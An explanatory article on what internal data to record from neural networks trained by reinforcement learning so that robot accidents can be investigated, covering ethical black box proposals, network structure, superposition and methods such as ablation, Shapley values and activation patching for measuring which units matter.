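# Which internal variables to record in a neural network trained by reinforcement learning

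## What is there to record inside a network trained by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Engineers have used it to train game-playing agents, robot controllers, and the language models behind chatbots. In nearly all of these systems, the part that learns is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Between an observation and the action that follows it, the network computes thousands or millions of intermediate numbers that nobody wrote or named.

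The lack of names starts to matter after an accident. Suppose a robot in a care home turns sharply and knocks over a resident. An investigator can work out what the robot did from its log, which holds sensor readings and motor commands, second by second. Working out why it turned is harder, because the reason lies somewhere in what the controller computed between the readings and the command. She can study those computations only if someone recorded them, or recorded enough to recompute them.

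### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, proposed that robots carry an ethical black box, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, to continuously store sensor data and "relevant internal status data". In a blog post of the same name, Winfield (2017) argued that nobody could properly investigate a robot accident without one.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot as sensors that feed a decision-making process, which sends commands to motors, and recommends that a data recorder store data from all three parts. For Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, the recorder would store camera images, sound, touches, the demanded and actual positions of each joint, battery level, network status and the robot's place in the room. It should also store the "high level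 decisions" of the robot's AI.

They test the idea on an invented accident. Rose, an elderly woman, falls at home, and her assistance robot fails to call for help. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, that its camera and navigation sensors were producing bad data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. Together with witness statements, the log is enough to explain the failure. But every fault is in a named part, such as a radio link or a camera. If a trained network had responded badly to good data, the same log would have shown good inputs and a bad output, but not what happened inside the network between them.

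A draft standard followed. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, specify the format of each record and give a sample from a small wheeled robot. Some of its fields:

| Field | Stored value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ebbD | 2022:04:20 | date |
| ebbT | 16:40:20:000 | time |
| actV | 001:-175.54 | left wheel angle |
| actV | 002:102.09 | right wheel angle |
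| irSe | 005:0.05 | infrared sensor 5 |
| irSe | 006:0.23 | infrared sensor 6 |
| irSe | 007:0.15 | infrared sensor 7 |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | turning left to avoid obstacle on right |

The decC field records the decision as a numeric code followed by a reason in words. The stored reason is only "obstacle detected". The fuller explanation in the right-hand column is the draft's comment, and an investigator would need the manufacturer's list of codes to recover it, because the draft leaves the codes' meaning to the manufacturer or operator. The draft also makes the field optional. When it is filled in, decC records the reason directly, which an investigator could otherwise only guess from the wheel angles and the raised readings on sensors 6 and 7.

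The reason is also easy to record. Winfield published code for an earlier recorder in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), where a decision to turn left by 40 degrees becomes the entry [2, 40, "avoid obstacle right"]. Such a robot's program contains a hand-written rule, roughly "if the right-hand sensors detect something near, turn left", and the programmer adds one line under it to log the reason. A trained network has no such rule to put the line under. It computes two wheel commands from the eight sensor readings through several rounds of arithmetic.

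### Symbols and numbers without names

Researchers describe this difference as symbolic versus sub-symbolic. A symbolic system works on items to which a programmer assigned a meaning, such as "obstacle" or "turn left". This is the classical, symbol-manipulating AI that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* contrasts with machine learning by neural networks. In a sub-symbolic system, the internal states are learned numbers, and researchers must work out afterwards what, if anything, they mean. Some systems combine the two. In *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues attach a partly symbolic cognitive model to a trained agent to explain its decisions.

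Early proposals for the black box were based largely on symbolic systems. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommends recording the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", a module that checks planned actions against ethical rules, so that an investigator can find out exactly why the robot chose wrongly. That works if the module reasons in readable steps. The paper acknowledges that research must still establish what data to record, how often, and over what period. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) still called designing such a recorder challenging, because it requires first identifying what to measure.

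The transparency standard described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) grades robots by how much information they give accident investigators. At level 2 the robot logs sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs; at level 3 it also logs high-level decisions, and at level 4 the reasons for them. A trained network can easily meet level 2, and arguably level 3, since its chosen action is a decision of a sort, but the reasons required at level 4 are harder to supply. Winfield, Booth and colleagues ask whether a deep network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand its behaviour. In one of their examples, a hospital vacuum cleaner, they judge level 4 unnecessary partly because the robot will not learn.

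Winfield and Jirotka (2018) went further in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, calling it "more or less impossible" to find out how a trained network reached a decision by examining its internal structure. That was too strong, because researchers have since partly succeeded. Still, that view explains why the black box literature offers so little guidance on which of a network's numbers to record. Following those numbers through the network helps show what the choices are.

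### The learning loop

A reinforcement learning agent repeats a loop. It receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game. Its network turns the frame into a probability for each available action, and the function from observation to probabilities is the agent's policy. The agent draws an action from those probabilities and takes it. The game returns a reward, often zero, and the next frame. After some number of steps, the training algorithm uses the rewards to change the weights, and the loop continues with a slightly different policy.

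How the update works is easiest to show with A3C, an algorithm from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) in which several copies of an agent play at once. The network has a second output besides the policy, the value estimate V, which predicts the total reward from the present state on. *PixelRL* (2019) sets out the calculation. Over n steps the algorithm forms a return

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

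where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards, sₙ is the state after n steps, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The difference between R and the network's earlier prediction V(s₀) is the advantage. Take five steps, γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 on the third step, and a predicted value of 2 at the end. Then R is 0.98 + 1.90 = 2.88. If the network had predicted 2.5 at the start, the advantage is 0.38: things went better than predicted, so the update raises the probability of the action taken. It also moves the value estimate towards 2.88.

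*Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016) describes a version of the algorithm in which each agent sends its proposed weight changes to a central server after every five actions, or when the game ends, and the server sends back new weights. The network's weights may therefore change between two moves made a second apart during training.

### One frame through a small agent

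*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a complete agent small enough to follow by hand. The agent's input is one greyscale frame of an Atari game, cropped to 80 × 80 pixels and scaled so that every pixel is a number between 0 and 1. The frame passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before.

The first four layers are convolutional. A filter, here a 3 × 3 grid of weights, moves across the image two pixels at a time. At each position, the network multiplies the nine pixels under the filter by the nine weights, adds the products and a constant, and usually applies a simple function to the sum. (The A3C network in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a rectifier, which replaces negative results with zero.) The result is called an activation, and the element that produces it is called a unit. Each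 filter produces a grid of activations, one for each position, and this grid is called a channel. Each convolutional layer in this agent has 32 filters and so 32 channels.

The next layer is a recurrent layer called an LSTM (long short-term memory), with 256 units. It takes in the output of the last convolutional layer and its own recurrent state from the previous time step. The recurrent state is the agent's only memory of earlier frames, and it consists of 256 numbers in the LSTM's output and 256 in an internal store. The final layer has one unit for each action and one for the value estimate. The softmax function turns the outputs of the action units into probabilities that sum to 1.

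The layer settings fix how many numbers there are at each stage. For a game with six actions the count comes to:

| Stage | Shape | Activations per step | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer 1 | 32 channels of 40 × 40 | 51,200 | 320 |
| Convolutional layer 2 | 32 channels of 20 × 20 | 12,800 | 9,248 |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 32 channels of 10 × 10 | 3,200 | 9,248 |
| Convolutional layer 4 | 32 channels of 5 × 5 | 800 | 9,248 |
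| LSTM | 256 units, two sets of numbers | 512 | about 1.08 million |
| Output | 6 actions and 1 value | 7 | 1,799 |

The agent computes about 68,500 activations for every frame of 6,400 pixels, using about 1.1 million weights. By comparison, a modern aircraft's flight recorder logs more than 1,000 parameters, according to Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, and an engineer chose and labelled each one. The table also shows that the number of activations in a part of the network is a poor guide to its importance. Three quarters of the activations are in the first layer, next to the pixels, while the agent's entire memory takes up only 512.

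Other agents of this period have a similar structure. The network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by 256 ordinary units. Each output unit estimates how much reward one action will bring, and there is no policy output. A3C uses the same layers but has policy and value outputs. *Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) uses three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 64 filters, followed by 512 units and policy and value outputs.

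### The candidates for a log

What a recorder could keep falls into four groups, and they differ a good deal in size and in how often they change.

The most obvious things to record are the numbers that enter and leave the network. The inputs are the observations, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which covers AI agents more broadly, counts the complete inputs to the model as necessary for reconstructing an incident. The outputs are the action, its probability and the value estimate. The probability is easy to forget but worth recording. An agent that draws its actions at random will sometimes take one to which the network gave a 3% chance, and an investigator who has only the action will look for a reason that doesn't exist. In a robot, a human operator or a safety system may override the network, so *Physical AI* (2026) says that records must keep the action the policy proposed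 separate from the action the robot executed.

Activations are new at every step and take by far the most space to store in full. They include the recurrent state, which is the agent's memory. Two identical frames can lead to different actions if the memory differs, so a log of the current frame alone may not determine what the network did. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019), in *DRLViz*, built a visual tool for examining this memory because, they argue, people can otherwise interpret only the input images and the output actions. *Intrinsic Robotic Introspection* (2020) describes a robot that handles objects and learns by reinforcement to choose among several behaviours. The paper proposes collecting the network's activations and learning a more abstract description of the robot's internal states from them. A log of such a robot could record the chosen behaviour by name, but explaining why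 the network chose it would still require the activations.

A network has many weights, but they change only during training. A robot that no longer learns needs only one stored copy, however long it runs, and someone may be able to compute the activations later from that copy and the inputs instead of storing them. During training, it is harder to track which weights produced each action. In *Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization*, separate processes called actors choose actions using local copies of the policy, which they refresh from time to time, while a learner keeps updating its own copy. An actor's action may therefore come from weights that the learner has already replaced, and a reader could attribute it to the wrong version of the network if the log doesn't record which version of the weights was used.

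The last group exists only during training: rewards, returns, advantages, the error that training tries to reduce, and the gradients, which show whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce that error. A trained robot in use computes none of these, and outside the simulator there may be no reward to record. The value estimate is a borderline case. It is used for training, and in A3C the choice of action does not depend on it, but the same network produces it at every step, so recording it takes almost no extra computation.

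### What the log is for

Which group to favour depends on what the logs are for. People want them for at least three reasons: to find out why training goes badly, to raise an alarm while a system runs, and to explain an incident afterwards.

An engineer whose agent has stopped improving, or has suddenly got worse, needs the training-only quantities, and needs to see how they change over millions of steps more than their values at single moments. Recording every activation at every step would be impractical. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* trained each agent for 40 million frames; if the network ran on every frame, its activations would come to about 2.7 trillion numbers, or 11 terabytes at four bytes each, for one agent on one game. It is more realistic to record averages, with complete snapshots at intervals.

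A live alarm needs variables that are available immediately and that change before the damage is done. Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments*, built a black box for robots that move beds and trolleys in hospitals. They note that logging alone helps with later analysis but does not detect faults as they happen, so they add monitors, such as one that checks whether a laser scanner is still sending messages. The black box records variables that someone has listed by name in a configuration file. A similar file for a neural network could list "layer 3, channel 17", but a technician could not tell from that location what to watch for.

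An alarm can manage without names, however. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, monitored three networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of many, and gave names to those features that reliably accompanied some recognisable fact, such as the gripper being near a bowl. An alarm built on the named features separated failing from successful runs with a score of 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An alarm built on the raw activations scored 0.988. The named features did halve the false alarms, but most of the warning was there in numbers that nobody could interpret. (Networks of this kind usually learn from demonstrations and not from reward, so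 the result is only suggestive for reinforcement learning.)

To help explain an incident, a variable must do more than change when something goes wrong, but there is no hurry to analyze it. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that an engineer studying a run afterwards can examine detailed control and logic data that would have distracted the operator supervising it. The paper recommends recording sensor data, without loss of detail if possible, along with the controller's variables over time.

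An investigator needs to find the variable inside the network that led to the wrong action. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. An observer can't tell from the robot's behavior whether the network misjudged where the bowl was or started to close too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near bowl" is not, their method classifies the error as an early decision to close. To test whether such features cause the action or only accompany it, they held single features at a high value while the robot ran. In one of the three networks, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved as predicted from at most 25% to at least 92% for twelve of fourteen kinds of movement.

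## Why can the important variables not be read off the network?

An engineer can stop a trained network at any step and print every number in it. For the small Atari agent above, the printout would contain about 68,500 activations per frame. A few of them may have determined the agent's action, but the printout does not show which ones.

The important variables are hard to read off a network partly because they have no names. The online essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* illustrates this with a textbook causal model in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, and either can wet the pavement. If someone replaces the labels with random strings, the model computes the same thing, but nobody can read it. One commenter replied that quantity matters too, since five unlabelled numbers are far easier to understand than 5,000. But an engineer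 who judged units one by one would go wrong even with unlimited patience, for reasons that already appear in networks of one or two units.

### Redundancy

Removing units one at a time, for example by setting each one's activation to zero, can fail to show which units matter, because either of two units may be enough to produce the same output. Suppose a network's output is min(1, h₁ + h₂) and both units have an activation of 1. The output is 1, and it stays 1 if either unit is removed, but it falls to 0 if both are. An engineer who removes one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters and leave both out of the log, even though they are the only units that determine the output.

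The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors, handles this case better. The method starts with no units and adds them one at a time, in every possible order. A unit's Shapley value is the average rise in output when that unit is added.

| Order | h₁ adds | h₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, then h₂ | 1 | 0 |
| h₂, then h₁ | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

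Each unit gets 0.5, and the two shares add up to the whole output.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, ran into the same problem in a tiny network that plays Space Invaders. They produced the network with an evolutionary algorithm rather than reinforcement learning, and it plays badly, averaging 337 points against 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. When they silenced each neuron on its own, neuron 0 seemed to make little difference. When they silenced neurons in many combinations and estimated each neuron's contribution using Shapley values, neuron 0 ranked first. Cutting the loop from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, but removing the whole neuron, including the loop, did almost none. Without its loop, the neuron still sends signals to the rest of the network, and wrong signals may harm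 play more than missing ones.

The number of combinations doubles with every extra unit, so in larger networks researchers can only sample them. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, sampled combinations of filters in Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs. Removing the 30 filters with the highest importance scores effectively destroyed its accuracy. Importance can therefore be concentrated in a few filters, and their method found those filters better than common methods based on how active each filter was.

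### Self-repair

In the two-unit example, removing h₁ does not change h₂. In language models, when one part of the network is removed, later parts often change their output and make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues gave a model with 7 billion weights prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. (Attention layers move information from one word's position to another's.) In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed much more to the answer than before, and other later layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the score that the answer had lost. They warn that a part may be important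 even if removing it has little effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair in many later layers of several models, though it was incomplete and noisy.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no backup switches on when something breaks, although the term suggests one. Suppose the output is x + r, where a later unit computes r = 0.3 − 0.7x. With x = 1, r is −0.4 and the output is 0.6. If an engineer sets x to 0, r rises to 0.3 and the output falls to 0.3. The rise in r looks like a backup response, but the formula for r is the same before and after the change. Removing x's direct contribution of 1 lowers the output by only 0.3 because the −0.7x term was already cancelling 0.7 of it.

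They tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They gradually weakened and reversed the signal in those neurons and measured 81 later components. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 worked against it. They had chosen the components because they were linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, an investigator who sees r = −0.4 in a log might mistake it for outweighed evidence against the decision, when it is an opposing response that occurs whenever x does.

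### The choice of axes

Even without redundancy, the units may be the wrong things to look at. Suppose a robot's network has one unit F for an obstacle in front and one unit S for an obstacle at the side, and the next layer computes the braking force as 3F + S. Now rotate the two units by 45 degrees, which means replacing them with

u = 0.71F + 0.71S and v = 0.71F − 0.71S

and change the next layer's weights to match, so that braking is 2.83u + 1.41v.

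| Obstacle | F | S | u | v | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 3 |
| At the side only | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

The robot brakes exactly as before, and so earns the same reward, but neither unit now stands for one obstacle. A recorder that kept only u would store 0.71 in both cases, and an investigator could not tell from it where the obstacle was. The network still holds that information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that rotating back recovers the original values. An investigator with both numbers and the right angle could therefore work out where the obstacle was.

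Most layers are not purely linear, which limits the freedom to rotate. A rectifier (ReLU) acts on one unit at a time and sets negative values to 0. If the rotated layer has one, v becomes 0 instead of negative when the obstacle is at the side, and the braking force is 2 instead of 1. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on which quantities are represented by single units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and expect it to encourage but not guarantee units with a single meaning.

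A network's behavior doesn't guarantee that each of its units has a clean meaning. For example, one unit can remain F while the other becomes u, which is a mixture. Neither is ever negative, so the ReLU changes nothing, and braking is 2F + 1.41u, which gives 3 and 1 as before. This network therefore behaves identically to the one with two clean units.

Some parts of a network have no such nonlinearity. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues give it as an example of a part where there's no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything in particular.

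### More features than units

So far, each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, has had its own unit. A layer can also represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case. One unit stores two features, each either 0 or 1, as their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. The next layer reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only one feature is present, h is 1 or −1 and both readings are right. If both are present, h is 0, so the next layer reads both as absent. When features are rare, sharing the unit still causes fewer errors than giving it to one feature. Suppose each feature is present in 5% of frames, independently of the other. Both are then present in 0.25% of frames, so the network is wrong in one frame in 400. If it used the unit only for the first feature and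 always assumed the second was absent, it would be wrong in one frame in 20.

Researchers had long suspected that networks represent more features than they have units, and in 2022 Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it. They trained very small networks to compress five invented features of varying importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The five directions overlap, so each feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others, and the ReLU filters out part of the disturbance. A layer with hundreds of units has room for far more directions that barely overlap.

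Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far this carried over to real networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that their work nevertheless prompted many attempts to separate features using dictionary learning. The sparse autoencoders that Ahmed and colleagues used on robot arms came out of those attempts.

Recent work keeps the idea but is more careful about what counts as evidence for it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. The rotated robot has only two features and two units, yet both units are mixtures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns against inferring superposition from mixed neurons, and describes superposition as something that certain architectures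 permit, not as an inevitable property of deep networks. Test scores for methods that separate features can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values, but which scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

Both explanations count against recording only selected units, so the choice of what to record depends less on which one is right. If researchers log a whole layer, they can try to untangle any mixed variables later, which may be impossible if they log only the twenty units that looked most interesting.

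### Present but unused

Even if a unit has a clear meaning, the network may not use it. Suppose one unit in the robot's network tracks how bright the room is, but every weight leading out of it is zero. A probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from activations, would predict the brightness perfectly from that unit, yet the unit would have no effect on what the robot did. The size of an activation doesn't show whether a unit matters either. A unit at 100 with an outgoing weight of 0 contributes nothing, while one at 0.01 with a weight of 1,000 contributes 10.

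Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, studied a small recurrent network trained to continue a chaotic series of numbers. One unit's activity barely fluctuated, yet by their Shapley-based measure it contributed a great deal to the output. They also cite a study of macaques in which researchers could decode task information from brain regions that played no causal part in the task.

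Probes can also miss information. In the example with two features in one unit, the best linear probe explains half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. The ReLU reading explains about 95% of it when each feature is present 5% of the time. A poor score from a linear probe may only mean that the probe was the wrong kind. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims about a feature in six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can predict the feature better with the activations than without them. To claim that a network uses the feature, the fifth level, a researcher has to change the feature and see the behaviour change by the expected route.

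In language models, information may also not last from one layer to the next. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for additions in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the average between neighbouring layers was about −0.2. If the two additions are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. They interpret this as each layer adding candidate features, some of which the next layer removes. That interpretation is less certain than the measurement, but a feature recorded at a single layer could well be one that the next layer removes.

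The best-known test of whether clear meaning goes with importance is older, and used image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, took three networks: a small one trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer one trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. For each unit, or each whole channel in the convolutional networks, they computed a selectivity index

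selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average activation for the class that excites the unit most and μ_rest is the average over all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. This is the sort of unit a person would pick out as a cat detector and want in the log.

They then set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In the digit network, selectivity and importance had a rank correlation of 0.095, which is close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less, though this correlation came mostly from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing the others.

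Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time, which weakens their result somewhat. If a network has five cat detectors, removing any one of them may do nothing, as in the min(1, h₁ + h₂) example. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this problem and suggests that it could explain why studies of selectivity disagree. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that a later group confirmed the result for single units, but that selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when they removed several units together. Morcos and colleagues also tested only selectivity for whole classes, and said they could not tell whether the finding extends to units that respond to a particular feature, such as an edge or a wheel. The result still supports a narrower conclusion, that a unit's being easy to name is not good evidence that the network depends on it.

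### When a channel is legible

Some individual units can still be read directly. Elhage and colleagues note that many neurons in the early layers of one well-known image network clearly detect curves and other simple shapes, though neurons this easy to interpret seem to be rare in large language models. In reinforcement learning, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues visually identified 11 channels that track the location of the goal (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023).

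Elhage and colleagues argue that two opposing pressures affect whether features align with single units. An elementwise nonlinearity encourages this alignment, while superposition, in which features share units, discourages it. An engineer is therefore more likely to find a single feature in a convolutional channel with a ReLU than in a coordinate of the residual stream. The chances also improve when the task involves few features for the size of the layer, or when features often occur together, since features that share units then interfere more. Training methods matter too. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made channels much less selective for single classes but increased the information each held about the classes overall.

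It also helps to know what to look for. In a maze, a person can compare a convolutional channel with the picture and see that the bright spot follows the goal, but there is no such picture for "the gripper is about to close". Finding some legible channels also doesn't mean finding all the important ones. When Mini and colleagues edited their 11 channels to point to a new location, they steered the agent less reliably than by moving the goal, which suggests that other parts of the network were tracking the goal too.

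## How is the importance of a layer, channel or unit measured?

Researchers usually measure a channel's importance by changing it and seeing how much the network's output changes. But a reinforcement learning agent has several outputs, and a channel can be essential to one and irrelevant to another.

### Important for which output?

Suppose an agent can turn left or right. Its final layer gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. An engineer removes channel A, restores it, and then removes channel B.

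| Network | Logits (left, right) | Probabilities | Preferred action | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2, 0 | 0.881, 0.119 | left | 5 |
| Without A | 1, 0 | 0.731, 0.269 | left | 5 |
| Without B | 1, −1 | 0.881, 0.119 | left | 2 |

Removing A does not change the preferred action, so an agent that always takes its most probable action would behave as before. An agent that draws its actions at random would turn right 27% of the time instead of 12%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this change in the whole distribution. With p for the old probabilities and q for the new ones,

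KL = Σ p ln(p/q) = 0.881 ln(0.881/0.731) + 0.119 ln(0.119/0.269) ≈ 0.067

in units called nats. It is zero only if the two policies are identical.

Removing B lowers both logits by 1 and the value estimate from 5 to 2. The policy doesn't change, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. An engineer who compared raw logits would wrongly conclude that B affects the agent's choices. In an agent like A3C, which doesn't use the value estimate to choose actions, B cannot explain why a trained robot turned left, but it could explain why training went wrong, because training uses the value estimate to compute every advantage.

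The remaining candidate is the return over a whole episode, which can give different results from the action-based measures. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that drives in a simulator by choosing a speed and a steering angle. They trained a second network to mask as much of the camera image as possible. When the masked image had to produce the same actions, the mask kept the white lines on both sides of the lane and the yellow line in the middle. When it only had to produce the same reward, the mask kept little more than the right-hand white line. In tests averaged over 100 random seeds, erasing the yellow line from the road hardly changed the agent's return, but erasing the right-hand line sharply reduced it.

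Yang and colleagues call the attention to the yellow line redundant, which is fair if the question is what the agent needs to drive well. An investigator who wants to know why the car steered by 0.15 instead of 0.12 has a different question, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that features found by matching actions help people predict actions. A more worrying result is that the action-matching method still highlighted the yellow line for an agent trained on roads without one. The experiment concerns parts of the image, not internal units, but the same choice between actions and return applies to both.

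A large change in an output can also leave the return almost unchanged. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where reaching a goal square earns 1. After they added a second goal, the network predicted about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise. Agents trained on these predictions still earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true rewards, because reaching a goal still had the highest predicted reward.

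### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's activation a(x) on input x with another value and measures the change in the chosen output. It takes one extra run per component and input. For the small Atari agent described earlier, that means 128 runs per frame to test every convolutional channel, or about 68,500 to test every activation separately. The result depends heavily on the replacement value.

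| Method | Replacement for a(x) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero may be far from the usual activations |
| Mean | The average of a over a set of reference inputs | The average may never occur |
| Resample | a(x′), from another input x′ drawn at random | The value may contradict the rest of the network |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the output least on average | Each component needs its own search |

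Setting a unit to zero can make it look important even when it carries no information about the frame. Suppose a unit outputs 5 in every frame. Mean ablation replaces the 5 with 5, so it has no effect. But the next layer was trained with that 5 as an input, so setting it to 0 may badly disrupt the output.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything in training. Only damage from deletion shows that the component was useful. All four methods delete all of the component's information about the current input, so any extra damage one method does compared with another must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore recommend the constant that does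 the least damage, which they find by gradient descent.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences in which it has to supply the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation reduced performance 33% as much as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. By their reasoning, about nine tenths of the importance measured by zero ablation was an artefact of using zero as the replacement value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when zeros replaced the removed parts.

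In reinforcement learning, the mean and the optimal constant also depend on the agent's behaviour, because that behaviour produces the reference inputs. A channel's average over a skilled agent's games may differ greatly from its average over a beginner's, so an engineer comparing two checkpoints needs to decide whether to use the same set of frames for both.

### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second run that someone has chosen to differ in one respect. For example, an engineer can run a robot's network on a frame with an obstacle and again on the same frame with the obstacle erased, then copy one channel from the second run into the first. If M is the output and a and a′ are the channel's activations in the two runs, the effect is

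Δ = M(a′) − M(a)

with the rest of the first run's input unchanged. If the robot stops braking, the channel carried the difference. With a recurrent agent, the engineer must also decide whether both runs start from the same memory.

Copying the channel from the obstacle-free run into the obstacle run tests whether it is necessary for braking, and copying it the other way tests whether it is sufficient. Sufficiency tests can find some backups that necessity tests miss. In the earlier example of two redundant units, removing either one has no effect, but restoring either one to a run where both are 0 raises the output from 0 to 1.

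The main drawback of patching is that it is slow. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for examining reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Patching the 64 attention and feed-forward layers of a model with 8 billion weights took about 30 minutes for one pair of answers on one high-end processor, and testing single units would take far longer.

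### States the network never meets

Both ablation and patching can put a network into a state that no real input produces. Suppose two units, x and y, store the cosine and sine of a pole's angle. For every real input, the point (x, y) lies on a circle of radius 1. At 45 degrees both values are about 0.71, and setting x to zero leaves (0, 0.71), which doesn't correspond to any angle. If the training angles are spread evenly around the circle, the mean of x is also 0, so mean ablation gives the same result.

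Resampling uses only real values, but it can combine them into states that never occur. Taking x from a pole at 0 degrees and y from a pole at 90 degrees gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(x + y − 1.5). On the circle, x + y never exceeds about 1.41, so this unit outputs 0 in every real state, but at (1, 1) it outputs 0.5. If the unit feeds the motor command, the engineer will see behaviour change because of a connection that is never active in normal use.

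Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that this is hard to avoid. If the real states fill almost any shape other than a box aligned with the units, swapping single coordinates between enough pairs of states will produce a state outside that shape. They also tested three common methods, including replacing a layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. In each case, the altered states were further from the real ones than two samples of real states were from each other.

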